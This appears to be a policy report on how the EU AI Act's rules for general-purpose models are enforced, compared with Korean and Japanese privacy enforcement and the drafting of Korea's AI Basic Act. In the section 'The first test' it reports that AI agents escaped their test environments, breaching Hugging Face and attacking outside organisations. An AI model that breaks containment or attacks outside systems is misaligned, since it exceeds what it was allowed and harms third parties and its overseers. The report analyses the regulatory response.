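A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Developers plan their compute before they start a large training run, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must show this. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

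The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the size of the model and its data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many users it has. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the member states may block. A statute that copies only the number leaves out both powers.

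Article 55 lists what the provider of a systemic-risk model must do:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
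- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity, so that nobody steals the weights, the numbers that make the network work.

The article does not fix how much testing is enough, what level of risk is too high, or what security is adequate.

### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail on the rules for general-purpose AI is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

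A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework setting out which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. According to a Commission statement quoted in Fortune (2026), it must examine four risks in every case: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The chapter also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and ten for a death.

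Signatories to the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Refusing carries no direct penalty, since a company may show in another way that it meets its legal duties. According to the Omnibus preamble, the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. A provider can use the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient.

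### Powers and fines

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could punish a breach. During that year the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them, as Lawfare explains. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of several providers, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

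Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from an AI model's provider. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the provider's programming interface or source code. It may appoint outside experts to do this. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials may question company staff.

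The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it can fine a provider for breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly, disobeying a required measure, or withholding access to the model.

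Procedural grounds for penalties may be more useful than substantive ones, because an official can prove from the file that a company didn't answer a letter, while proving that a risk assessment was inadequate means arguing with the model's developers about how it behaves. The EU can use either kind of penalty, but Japan's draft amendment, as reported so far, has only procedural ones.

Fines for breaking the rules on AI systems follow a separate scale. They can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. National authorities impose most of these fines, but the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should cover the main products of the large AI labs. To enforce the rules on these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and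 seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. It can also charge a company that refuses to comply up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For now the Office can use these powers only to enforce the bans and the transparency duties, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

### The first test

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against any provider of general-purpose AI models. It came close to doing so within months of getting its enforcement powers, after AI agents at two companies broke out of their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations.

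OpenAI and Anthropic both informed EU officials, JURIST reports. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, still complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog post. The Commission was in talks with both companies on 31 July, Reuters reported in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

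The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. Requests about the two incidents followed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

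Bloomberg's sources said in early December that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies have a fairly good defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and Bloomberg's sources think the breaches could count as a failure to do so. The wording supports the Commission more strongly if the model that escaped was a version of one already on sale than if it was wholly unreleased.

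Timing may also be an obstacle. Both breaches happened after the duties took effect but before the power to fine did on 2 August, so a fine for the breaches themselves might look retroactive. A fine for incomplete answers given since then would not, which is another reason to expect the procedural grounds to matter.

### What a copied text does not bring along

Article 55 would fill less than a page of the Korean or Japanese statute book, so the standard of good compliance has to come from elsewhere. In Europe, the Code supplies much of it. The Code is public, so a ministry outside the EU could adopt it by reference, which makes it the easiest part of the EU's supporting framework to borrow. But companies take a voluntary code more seriously when the authority behind it can act against those that fall short.

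The high-risk rules depend even more on technical standards and national authorities. The best evidence is that the EU had to postpone these rules even though it had the full text from 2024. The requirement for "appropriate" accuracy means little until European standards bodies define it for a given kind of product, and countries must set up national authorities before inspections can begin.

The AI Office's ability to gather evidence depends on its staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, a small number for supervising some of the best-funded companies in the world. The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the usual negotiations over the EU budget. The Office also has a lead scientific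 adviser, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Those companies have a commercial reason to report a developer that gives them poor documentation, so the Office doesn't have to find every breach itself.

Legal authority and experience also matter. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, so one decision can cover 27 countries. Its power to close a case in return for binding promises, and its daily penalties of up to 5%, closely follow EU competition law, under which it has fined American technology companies billions of euros. The EU courts can cancel or change an AI fine, but they have upheld large parts of the biggest competition fines. Companies deciding whether to ignore the AI Office know this record, which a ministry imposing its first fine on a foreign developer would lack.

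The Commission has never ordered a frontier model off the market, and competition fines are weak evidence of whether it would. Unlike a fine, a withdrawal would cut off the European companies and public bodies that rely on the model for their daily work, and they would complain to the same governments that want the Act enforced.

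## How did European privacy law fare in Korea and Japan?

Korea and Japan both borrowed from European privacy law years ago, so it offers better evidence of how European rules work abroad than Europe's frontier-model rules, which are too new to show this. Each country now has a general privacy statute, an independent regulator and an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely.

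Their enforcement records are very different. In June 2026 Korea's regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 624.7 billion won, about $409 million. Japan's regulator has never fined a company, because it has no power to do so. (Both regulators use the English name Personal Information Protection Commission, which Koreans shorten to PIPC and the Japanese to PPC.)

### Two statutes older than the GDPR

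Japan passed its Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) in 2003 and Korea passed its Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) in 2011, both before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. The drafters drew on the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines and, especially in Korea, on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR later replaced. The directive already restricted exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection, so governments that traded with Europe had a reason to study it.

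Before 2003 Japan had a statute on personal data in government computers, and ministries issued guidelines for private companies. The pressure for a general law was mostly domestic. In 1999 the government promised a privacy law to get the Diet to approve a network linking every municipality's resident register. The resulting law was mild. Each ministry supervised its own industries, and businesses holding data on no more than 5,000 people were exempt. The Act had no special rules for sensitive data, such as medical history, or for sending data abroad. A company that broke the main duties faced a penalty only if it then disobeyed a minister's order.

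Before PIPA, Korea had one statute for public bodies and another, the Network Act, for online services, which left many ordinary businesses uncovered. In 2008, leaks at the shopping site Auction and the oil refiner GS Caltex each exposed more than ten million people. PIPA then covered nearly everyone who handled personal data. The Constitution also helps explain why Korean privacy law is strict. It does not mention personal data, but according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the Constitutional Court derives a right to control one's own data from the rights to personality and privacy.

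PIPA's weak point was its regulator. In 2011, the PIPC could deliberate and advise, but the interior ministry held most of the enforcement powers, and a separate communications regulator oversaw online services.

### What Europe asked for

Since a 2015 judgment of the EU's highest court, a country has needed protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's to qualify for adequacy. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the country has an independent supervisory authority, and in 2015 neither Korea nor Japan had one with general enforcement powers. The prospect of adequacy thus gives governments an incentive to change their laws. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, count such incentives among the ways EU rules get into foreign statutes, along with a belief that the European rules are good.

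Japan reformed the APPI in 2015. Recording Law's *Japan Data Privacy Laws* (2026), a compliance guide, describes how the reform moved enforcement from several ministries to a single commission, the PPC, and ended the exemption for small holders of data. The reform also created a category of sensitive information and restricted transfers abroad. These changes seem to follow European requirements, though Japan also had its own reasons. The PPC grew out of a smaller body that the government set up in 2014 to supervise My Number, its new national identity number.

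Other parts of the reform were a response to a scandal. In 2014 the education company Benesse found that an engineer working for a contractor had copied data on tens of millions of parents and children and sold it to name-list brokers, who trade in contact details. The Diet made it a crime to sell a customer database for illicit gain and required companies to keep records when they pass on personal data.

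The 2015 text still fell short of European standards. The PPC filled the gaps in 2018 with Supplementary Rules, which bound Japanese companies only when they handled data sent from the EU. The rules treated trade union membership and sexual orientation as sensitive data for Europeans but not for Japanese customers. Companies also had to give Europeans access to data due for deletion within six months, use data only for the purpose for which it was first collected in Europe, and meet stricter conditions before sending it on to a third country. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in January 2019, and Japan recognised the EU in return.

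This transplant applied only to foreigners, but in 2020 the Diet extended one part of it, access rights over short-lived data, to everyone. Talks have continued on widening the adequacy arrangement to academic research and the public sector, according to 渡邉 and 越田 (2026), *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告*, a law firm's digest of the PPC's annual report.

Korea's bid for an EU adequacy decision stalled because its Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) lacked independence and powers. In January 2020 the National Assembly made the PIPC a central agency that decides cases independently and gave it the privacy powers of the interior ministry and the communications regulator. The same package let companies use pseudonymised data for statistics and research without consent, which Korean industry had wanted for years, so Europe was again only part of the reason for the reform. The European Commission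 adopted Korea's adequacy decision in December 2021, after the PIPC had issued extra rules for European data, much as Japan had. The decision covers public bodies as well as companies.

| Change | Pressure from Europe | Cause at home |
|---|---|---|
| APPI, 2003 | Weak: the directive's limits on data exports | The resident-register network |
| Japan's crime of selling databases, 2015 | None | The Benesse leak |
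| Japan's independent PPC, 2016 | Strong | Supervision of My Number |
| Japan's Supplementary Rules, 2018 | The whole reason | None |
| Korea's 3% ceiling on fines, 2014 | Little or none | Leaks at credit card companies |
| Korea's independent PIPC, 2020 | Strong | Overlapping regulators; industry's wish to use data |
| Korea's fines on total sales, 2023 | Not a condition, but the GDPR was a model | A trade for fewer criminal penalties |

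The European Commission did not insist on large fines. When it recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019, the most a company could be fined for disobeying an order from the Japanese regulator, the PPC, was 300,000 yen (about €2,400). The Commission accepted this because the orders were binding and backed by criminal penalties. Adequacy therefore explains fairly well why both countries have an independent regulator, but not why Korea issues fines in the hundreds of billions of won.

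### How Korea came to fine by turnover

Korea's large privacy fines go back to 2014, when it emerged that a contractor had stolen about 100 million records from three credit card companies. That year the Assembly raised the maximum fine under the Network Act from 1% to 3% of the sales related to the violation, two years before the EU adopted the GDPR with its ceiling of 4% of worldwide turnover. Korean lawmakers may have known of the EU's draft, but they also had a domestic model in Korean competition law, which had long based fines on turnover.

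PIPA took over this fine, capped at 3% of sales, in 2020, still only for online services. The 2023 reform extended it to everyone who handles personal data and based the 3% on the company's total sales, minus any the company can show had nothing to do with the violation. A retailer with annual sales of 10 trillion won, one trillion of it through an app that leaked data, would have faced a maximum fine of 30 billion won under the old rule. The maximum is now 300 billion won unless the retailer proves that its other business is unrelated. The PIPC uses sales from the three years before the incident, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined Record 624.9 Billion Won*.

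After a series of leaks in 2025, lawmakers backed raising the ceiling on fines to 10% for repeated or very serious violations. The PIPC imposed all the fines in the table below under the 3% ceiling.

| Decision | Company | Fine (won) | Conduct | In court by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Facebook (now Meta) | 6.7 billion | Passing users' data to app operators | Upheld by the Supreme Court |
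| September 2022 | Google | 69.2 billion | Tracking users on other sites for advertising | Upheld at first instance |
| September 2022 | Meta | 30.8 billion | The same | Upheld at first instance; Meta appealed |
| May 2024 | Kakao | 15.1 billion | Leak from a chat service | Before the Seoul High Court |
| August 2025 | SK Telecom | 134.8 billion | Leak of subscribers' SIM data | First hearing in September 2026 |
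| June 2026 | Coupang | 423.6 billion | Leak affecting 37.55 million people | Still payable during the lawsuit |
| June 2026 | Coupang | 201.1 billion | Collecting activity records without consent | Suspended until after the first ruling |
| July 2026 | KT | 54.0 billion | Leak | No ruling |

The Facebook decision was the first sanction imposed by the reorganised PIPC, which had opened three months earlier. Facebook had given the data of at least 3.3 million members to about 10,000 app operators, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Dismisses Meta's Final Appeal*. Meta argued that the information was not personal data because it was already on users' public profiles, but lost in three courts.

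In the 2022 cases, Google and Meta had tracked people across other companies' websites and apps and used the records to target advertising. The PIPC called this its first sanction over such data and the largest privacy fine in Korea up to then (개인정보보호위원회, *개인정보위, 구글과 메타의 개인정보 불법 수집 제재*, 2022). The fines were small next to either company's income, but the PIPC had decided whether Meta or the website that installs Meta's tracking tool must get the user's consent, a question on which the companies had a serious defence.

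Coupang's 2026 fine was about four times the total the PIPC had imposed in 2025 (김, *개인정보위, 쿠팡 6247억 '철퇴'…작년 과징금 총액 4배*, ZDNet Korea, 2026). Critics called it disproportionate. Lee (2026), in *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns*, described it as four times SK Telecom's. That comparison overstates the gap, because about a third of Coupang's total was for tracking unrelated to the leak. The leak fine alone was about three times SK Telecom's, and about twice as much per person affected (roughly 11,000 won against about 6,000).

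KT, another telecoms company, paid less than either. Officials attributed the difference to how many people each leak affected and what kind of data got out, although they took a serious view of KT customers' losses to fraudulent small payments (김 and 박, 2026, *KT 540억·SKT 1348억…개인정보 유출 과징금, 왜 차이났나*).

This evidence does not show that the fines made Korean data safer. SK Telecom, KT and Coupang are among the country's largest companies, and all three had data leaks after the 2023 reform raised the maximum fine. The best case for deterrence is that the very large fines are recent, so boards had not seen one on this scale when they set their security budgets.

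### What the courts did with the fines

Korean companies contest most large fines, so judges matter nearly as much as the regulator. Korea's Ministry of Justice reports in *The PIPC Wins Lawsuits against Google and Meta* (2025) that the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed the two companies' claims in separate rulings in January 2025. In *Seoul Administrative Court Affirms PIPC’s sanction on Meta* (2025), the Korean digital rights group Open Net called the Meta ruling the first in the world to hold Meta responsible instead of the website operators. The group also said in its headline that Meta had "yet to mend" its practice, more than two years after the order. On appeal, Meta persuaded the judges to accept part of its request for expert testimony on how digital advertising works, according to the legal news service MLex. MLex expected the case to last well into 2026.

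The PIPC also lost a case in 2023, when the Supreme Court (대법원) dismissed its appeal against the online shop Wemakeprice in *2022두68923 시정명령 등 처분 취소청구의 소*. The case arose from a Black Friday promotion in November 2018, during which some customers could see other people's details. The former communications regulator had imposed the sanction, and the PIPC inherited the lawsuit along with the relevant powers.

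Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, argued at the Seoul High Court in September 2026 that what got out did not amount to a leak of personal data. The two sides also disagreed over whether its security had been adequate, according to 박's *'개인정보 유출' 카카오 151억 과징금 불복 항소심 시작…"유출 아냐" vs "보안조치 미흡* (2026). SK Telecom's suit to cancel its fine had its first hearing that month, more than a year after the decision, according to a court calendar in 백's *[금주 재판일정] 尹 '재판 위증' 항소심 선고…SKT 과징금 1300억 취소 소송 시작* (2026).

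A Korean fine takes effect even if the company sues, unless the court suspends it. The company has to request a suspension and show an urgent need to prevent damage that would be hard to repair. On 5 November 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court refused to suspend the leak fine, according to 박's *법원, 개인정보 유출 쿠팡에 개보위 4200억원 과징금 유지* (2026), but it suspended the accompanying orders for Coupang to correct its practices and publicise the sanction. On 6 November the same court suspended the tracking fine and its accompanying orders until 30 days after the first-instance judgment, as reported in 서울신문's *‘이용자 기록 무단수집’ 쿠팡 2000억대 과징금 효력정지* (2026).

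The leak ruling is the more instructive of the two for AI law. An order to change conduct is easier to suspend than a fine, because a court can return the money if the company wins but can't easily undo the publicity or the cost of rebuilding a system. The problem would be greater with an order to withdraw an AI model, since the provider could argue that its customers would have moved to a rival by the time it won.

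### Japan's preference for guidance

The PPC can give a company guidance or advice, then recommend that it stop a violation, then order it to act on the recommendation. In urgent cases it can issue an emergency order without a prior recommendation. Only disobeying an order is punishable, so the fine is an indirect penalty for the violation. In 2020 the Diet raised the maximum fine for a company from 300,000 yen to 100 million yen. The new maximum is roughly a billion won, less than a six-hundredth of the Coupang fine.

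In the year to March 2026 the PPC processed 17,139 reports of leaks and similar incidents from private organisations. 渡邉 and 越田 count 455 cases of guidance or advice, two recommendations and one order in that year. The year before, there were 395 cases of guidance, one recommendation and no orders. The PPC's English summary gives 333 cases of guidance and three recommendations for the year before that.

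Most of the incidents were too minor for anything stronger. Nearly 94% affected no more than 1,000 people, and a Japanese minister told reporters that the typical case was a hospital or pharmacy handing papers to the wrong person. But 121 leaks exposed more than 50,000 people each, and neither of that year's two recommendations concerned a leak. Both went to name-list brokers. One broker, Business Planning, had sold names and addresses knowing that the buyers might be criminals. It also received the year's only order, which was the PPC's first emergency order, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*.

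Earlier orders also went to fringe operators. In 2020 the PPC ordered two websites to stop showing the home addresses of bankrupt people on a map, and in January 2023 it filed a criminal complaint over a similar site whose operator had ignored an order. Well-known companies almost never receive orders. In 2019 the PPC made its first recommendation, to Recruit Career, which runs a job site for students. The company had been selling employers scores that predicted how likely each student was to turn down a job offer. It shut the service down and paid no fine.

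This may be a sensible way to deal with companies that care about their reputation. 渡邉 and 越田 explain that the APPI expressly allows the PPC to publish a company's name only when the company has disobeyed an order, but that in practice the PPC often does so when it makes a recommendation, and sometimes after mere guidance. Publicity can be expensive. Benesse booked a special loss of 26 billion yen after its leak, far more than any fine then available. A list broker that sells to fraudsters has no reputation to lose, which is probably why the PPC has had to issue orders against such brokers.

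Leak statistics cannot show which country protects people better, because Korea and Japan count and report different things. But Japanese privacy law relies on companies' willingness to obey, and the PPC can threaten unwilling companies with only weak penalties.

### The 2026 surcharge

Japan has now begun to change this. On 10 July 2026 the Diet passed an amendment to the APPI that adds an administrative surcharge, which the PPC itself can order. The amendment makes a trade-off similar to the one in Korea's 2020 package. 三宅法律事務所's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026) describes easier data use, notably for statistics, in exchange for stronger orders and penalties. Companies may share personal data without consent to produce statistical results, which include AI training where the risk to individuals is low. They may face the surcharge if they go beyond the purpose they disclosed.

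The surcharge has five conditions, as A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) sets out:

- the violation belongs to a listed category, broadly improper use, provision or acquisition of personal information, or a breach of the new rules on statistics
- the company received money or something else of value for it, or for stopping it
- the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent it
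- the harm to people's rights and interests is significant
- it affected more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge corresponds to what the company received, and a Cabinet Order will set the method of calculation. A broker that sells 20,000 people's details for two million yen would therefore owe about two million yen. A retailer that lost 30 million customers' data through bad security would owe nothing, because the Act's surcharge does not cover security failures and nobody paid the retailer for the leak. The PPC's expert group had discussed covering serious security failures. Neither SK Telecom's leak nor Coupang's would have led to a surcharge in Japan. The outcome of a tracking case like Meta's is less clear, since advertisers pay Meta to show advertisements and only indirectly for the tracking.

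A surcharge equal to the gain is also weak as a deterrent. Suppose a company gains G from a violation and the PPC catches it with probability p. On average it keeps

G − pG = (1 − p)G,

which is positive unless the company is certain to be caught. Bad publicity and criminal penalties add to the cost, but the surcharge alone does not make a violation unprofitable. Korea's ceiling has no such link to the gain.

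Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* (2026) described the surcharge's target as malicious businesses that repeatedly break the law. The Act does not require repeated violations, but it does require profit, carelessness and serious harm together, so few other companies will meet its conditions. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that foreign companies are covered when they handle data on people in Japan in order to sell to them. The heavier criminal penalties apply from January 2027. The surcharge may not start until July 2028, 25 years after the original Act.

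### Why the results diverged

The two regimes look much alike on some questions of the enforceability test and far apart on others.

| Question | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the trigger catch? | Nearly everyone who handles personal data | The same, since the 2015 reform took effect |
| What counts as a breach? | Detailed security standards in a PIPC notice | A general duty, with guidelines |
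| Who can obtain the evidence? | The PIPC, with help from the state's internet security agency | The PPC, partly through ministries |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to 3% of sales | Nothing until the company disobeys an order |
| Can the cost reach a foreign provider? | Yes: Google and Meta | On paper, but no large case |
| Who at home wants enforcement? | Legislators, the press and campaign groups | Few organised groups; business opposed surcharges |

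Korean and Japanese privacy law differ most in what a violation costs a company, which explains much of the rest. A regulator that can impose fines has a reason to spend two years investigating Google, and a company facing such a fine has a reason to go to court, where judges then rule on what the law means. In Japan, a company that receives guidance has nothing to appeal, so courts rarely rule on the limits of the regulator's powers. Japanese company law went through a similar period when almost nobody brought derivative suits.

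That does not explain why Korea chose large fines and Japan did not. Japan's competition authority regularly collects surcharges, which casts doubt on the common explanation that Japanese officials prefer persuasion. In the year to March 2026, for example, it ordered a trailer manufacturer to pay about 3.3 billion yen for its part in a cartel, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). Japanese legal culture is evidently compatible with a regulator that fines, provided the Diet has given it the power.

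Organised interests, the factor Kahn-Freund stressed, fit the facts better. Data leaks in Korea exposed tens of millions of people at a time, often including the resident registration numbers they used for banking and shopping, and politicians had much to gain by punishing the companies responsible. The PIPC began investigating Google and Meta after press reports and criticism in the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. In Japan, businesses were the most vocal. When the PPC proposed a surcharge in 2024, Keidanren, the main business federation, and other industry groups objected, and the government's bill slipped from 2025 to 2026. Reputable companies can expect never to pay the surcharge that survived.

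Detailed rules help regulators, but they also protect companies. In 2015 Korea's Supreme Court rejected the claims of customers affected by the 2008 data leak at Auction, largely because the company had met the technical standards officials had written.

Neither country has solved the problem that regulated companies hold the records regulators need as evidence. Korea's cases show this more clearly because more was at stake. The PIPC said it would file a criminal complaint against Coupang for obstructing its investigation. In July 2026 it also asked the police to investigate the telecoms company LG Uplus over the destruction of evidence, according to 장's *개보위, KT에 과징금 540억...LGU+ 증거인멸 수사의뢰* (2026). Large fines give companies more reason to destroy records, so a regulator that can impose them also needs strong rules on preserving logs.

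Korea's record is most impressive with foreign companies, though it has a limit. Google and Meta earn advertising money in Korea and can't easily give it up. Coupang is a mixed case because its warehouses and customers are in Korea but its parent is listed in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak had grown into a diplomatic dispute with Washington. Coupang said it would take legal action, and Lee (2026), in *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*, expected an American backlash. The PIPC went ahead with the fine anyway.

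### Is privacy a fair guide to AI law?

There are good reasons to doubt that these lessons apply to AI. Privacy regulators in both countries had years to learn, and the duties they enforced were old and fairly well understood before the large cases began. A data leak has identifiable victims and a known date, but a frontier AI developer's duty to assess catastrophic risk involves neither. A country also cannot earn anything like an adequacy decision by copying the EU AI Act.

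Age, however, explains less than the objection assumes. Japan's statute is eight years older than Korea's, and its independent commission opened four years before Korea's reorganised one, so if experience were enough, Japan would have the stronger record. Within months of getting its powers, Korea's PIPC imposed a fine that three courts went on to uphold. The objection is right that the PIPC did not start from nothing, since it inherited staff, case files and a ready-made fine from the older regulators. But the Japanese ministries also had over a decade of practice to hand on, and that practice consisted of issuing guidance.

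The objection is much stronger on the content of the duties. Korean officials could hold Coupang to written standards on access and encryption keys, but no comparable standards yet exist for testing a frontier model. Privacy is therefore a favourable case for the transplant, and an AI rule may fail even where a privacy rule worked. But where a borrowed privacy rule went unenforced because it carried no penalty, a vaguer AI rule without a penalty will very probably go unenforced too.

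Both regulators have already applied privacy law to AI developers. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' details. Korea's PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, under $3,000, for failing to report the leak in time. That year, Japan's PPC warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent but imposed no penalty. In these cases, which involved an AI company and a minor breach, the gap in penalties between the two countries almost disappeared.

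In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea without a formal order, after the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had questioned how the app handled data. The PIPC found that the app had sent users' prompts to a company in China without their consent, and downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek had changed its privacy terms. It is hard to say how much the suspension was due to the threat of a fine and how much to bad publicity, since DeepSeek was facing bans by government bodies in several countries at the time.

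The PIPC could at least threaten large fines. The AI Basic Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a twenty-thousandth of what Coupang has been told to pay, and the ministry that would impose it is also responsible for promoting the AI industry.

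## Which parts of Korea's AI Basic Act come from Europe?

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) began planning an AI law before the EU had drafted one. In its National AI Strategy of December 2019, the government promised a basic law on AI and a principle of "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could launch products freely and officials would step in only when problems appeared. The European Commission published its white paper on AI two months later. The law that the National Assembly passed in December 2024 omits the Korean principle. Like the EU AI Act, it includes a list of sensitive fields, human oversight of the AI used in them, and labels on deepfakes.

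### From 19 bills to one act

The fullest account of the drafting is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), by a law professor at Seoul National University who took part in the debate. Park recalls advising the ministry's leaders not to follow the EU Act when they asked for expert advice right after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Park has opposed the EU model ever since and belongs to a presidential council that wants the Korean Act amended, so the article's harsher judgements of the ministry's motives call for some caution. The consultation is still good evidence that officials were weighing the European text while the first Korean bills were taking shape.

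An earlier bill, from 2020, had stalled partly because critics thought it favoured industry over citizens, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. The ministry then gave the drafting to one of its agencies, with help from four successive expert task forces. Lawmakers in the 2020–2024 Assembly introduced eleven bills, one of them in July 2021, about ten weeks after the Commission's proposal. Korean ministries often rely on legislators to introduce their bills, which avoids the public notice and regulatory impact assessment that a government bill needs. This practice also means there are fewer official papers explaining why a clause was included.

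In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a bill combining these proposals. Citizens' groups attacked its "allow first" principle. That August the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting the principle and adding a human rights impact assessment. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

The new Assembly started again with 19 bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The science committee merged them and unanimously approved the result on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). During this round the lawmakers renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI". The EU Act requires a public summary of training data. Korea's culture ministry had raised the question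 of making companies store or disclose their training data, but no such rule reached the final text.

The judiciary committee took up the bill on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes disputes over the law's scope, copyright, and a clause added late that covered fact-finding investigations by the ministry. The ministry replied that follow-up legislation could deal with the problems. The committee's chairman agreed that the bill was unfinished but wanted it to go ahead anyway. Nine days later the full Assembly passed it with 260 of 264 votes.

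### What the ministry, campaigners and companies wanted

Park attributes the ministry's choices to speed and jurisdiction. A single law for AI in every industry gave MSIT authority that other ministries would have claimed for their own fields. MSIT officials publicly described the bill as balancing promotion and regulation. According to Park, they implied informally that its main purpose was to create a legal basis for promoting AI, and that the regulatory parts were included to win support from citizens' groups and progressive lawmakers.

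Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy were among the groups that wanted a European-style law with bans on some uses of AI. The Act included the sensitive fields they sought and dropped "allow first", but it did not include any bans.

Korean technology companies had more influence in these talks than their European counterparts usually have. Naver handles about 63% of Korean web searches and Google about 30%, and Kakao dominates messaging. The Korean companies welcomed state support for AI but worried about the proposed duties. American companies lobbied too. In 2021 the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked for clearer definitions of "user" and "high-risk AI" and warned against turning ethical principles into legal rules. After the Act passed, CCIA (2025), another American trade association,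 asked the ministry to separate the duties of those who build AI systems from the duties of those who deploy them. The EU Act already does this, so CCIA was in effect asking Korea to follow European law more closely on this point.

### Provision by provision

Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, since any two laws about AI in sensitive fields are likely to mention hiring and hospitals. An unusual phrase that appears in both texts is much stronger evidence, as is a drafter's own statement or a dated draft.

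| Provision | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Infers predictions, recommendations and decisions | The same, plus "content" | The OECD, whose definition the EU also followed | Close wording |
| Sensitive fields | Ten listed fields, plus any that a decree adds | Eight fields, plus safety parts of regulated products | EU for the idea, Canada for the name | Park's account; resemblance |
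| Duties in those fields | Risk plan, explanation, user protection, human oversight, records | Most of these, plus data quality, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity | EU | Resemblance; the ministry's guideline names the EU Act and an American framework |
| Prohibited practices | None | Eight in the 2024 text, more since | Nothing borrowed | Campaigners asked for bans |
| Notice and labels | Advance notice to users; labels on AI output and deepfakes | Notice from chatbots; machine-readable marks; labels on deepfakes | EU | Close wording in one exception |
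| Impact assessment | Effort duty, with preference in public buying | Mandatory for public bodies and some private users | EU and Korea's Human Rights Commission; the buying preference looks Korean | Drafting record |
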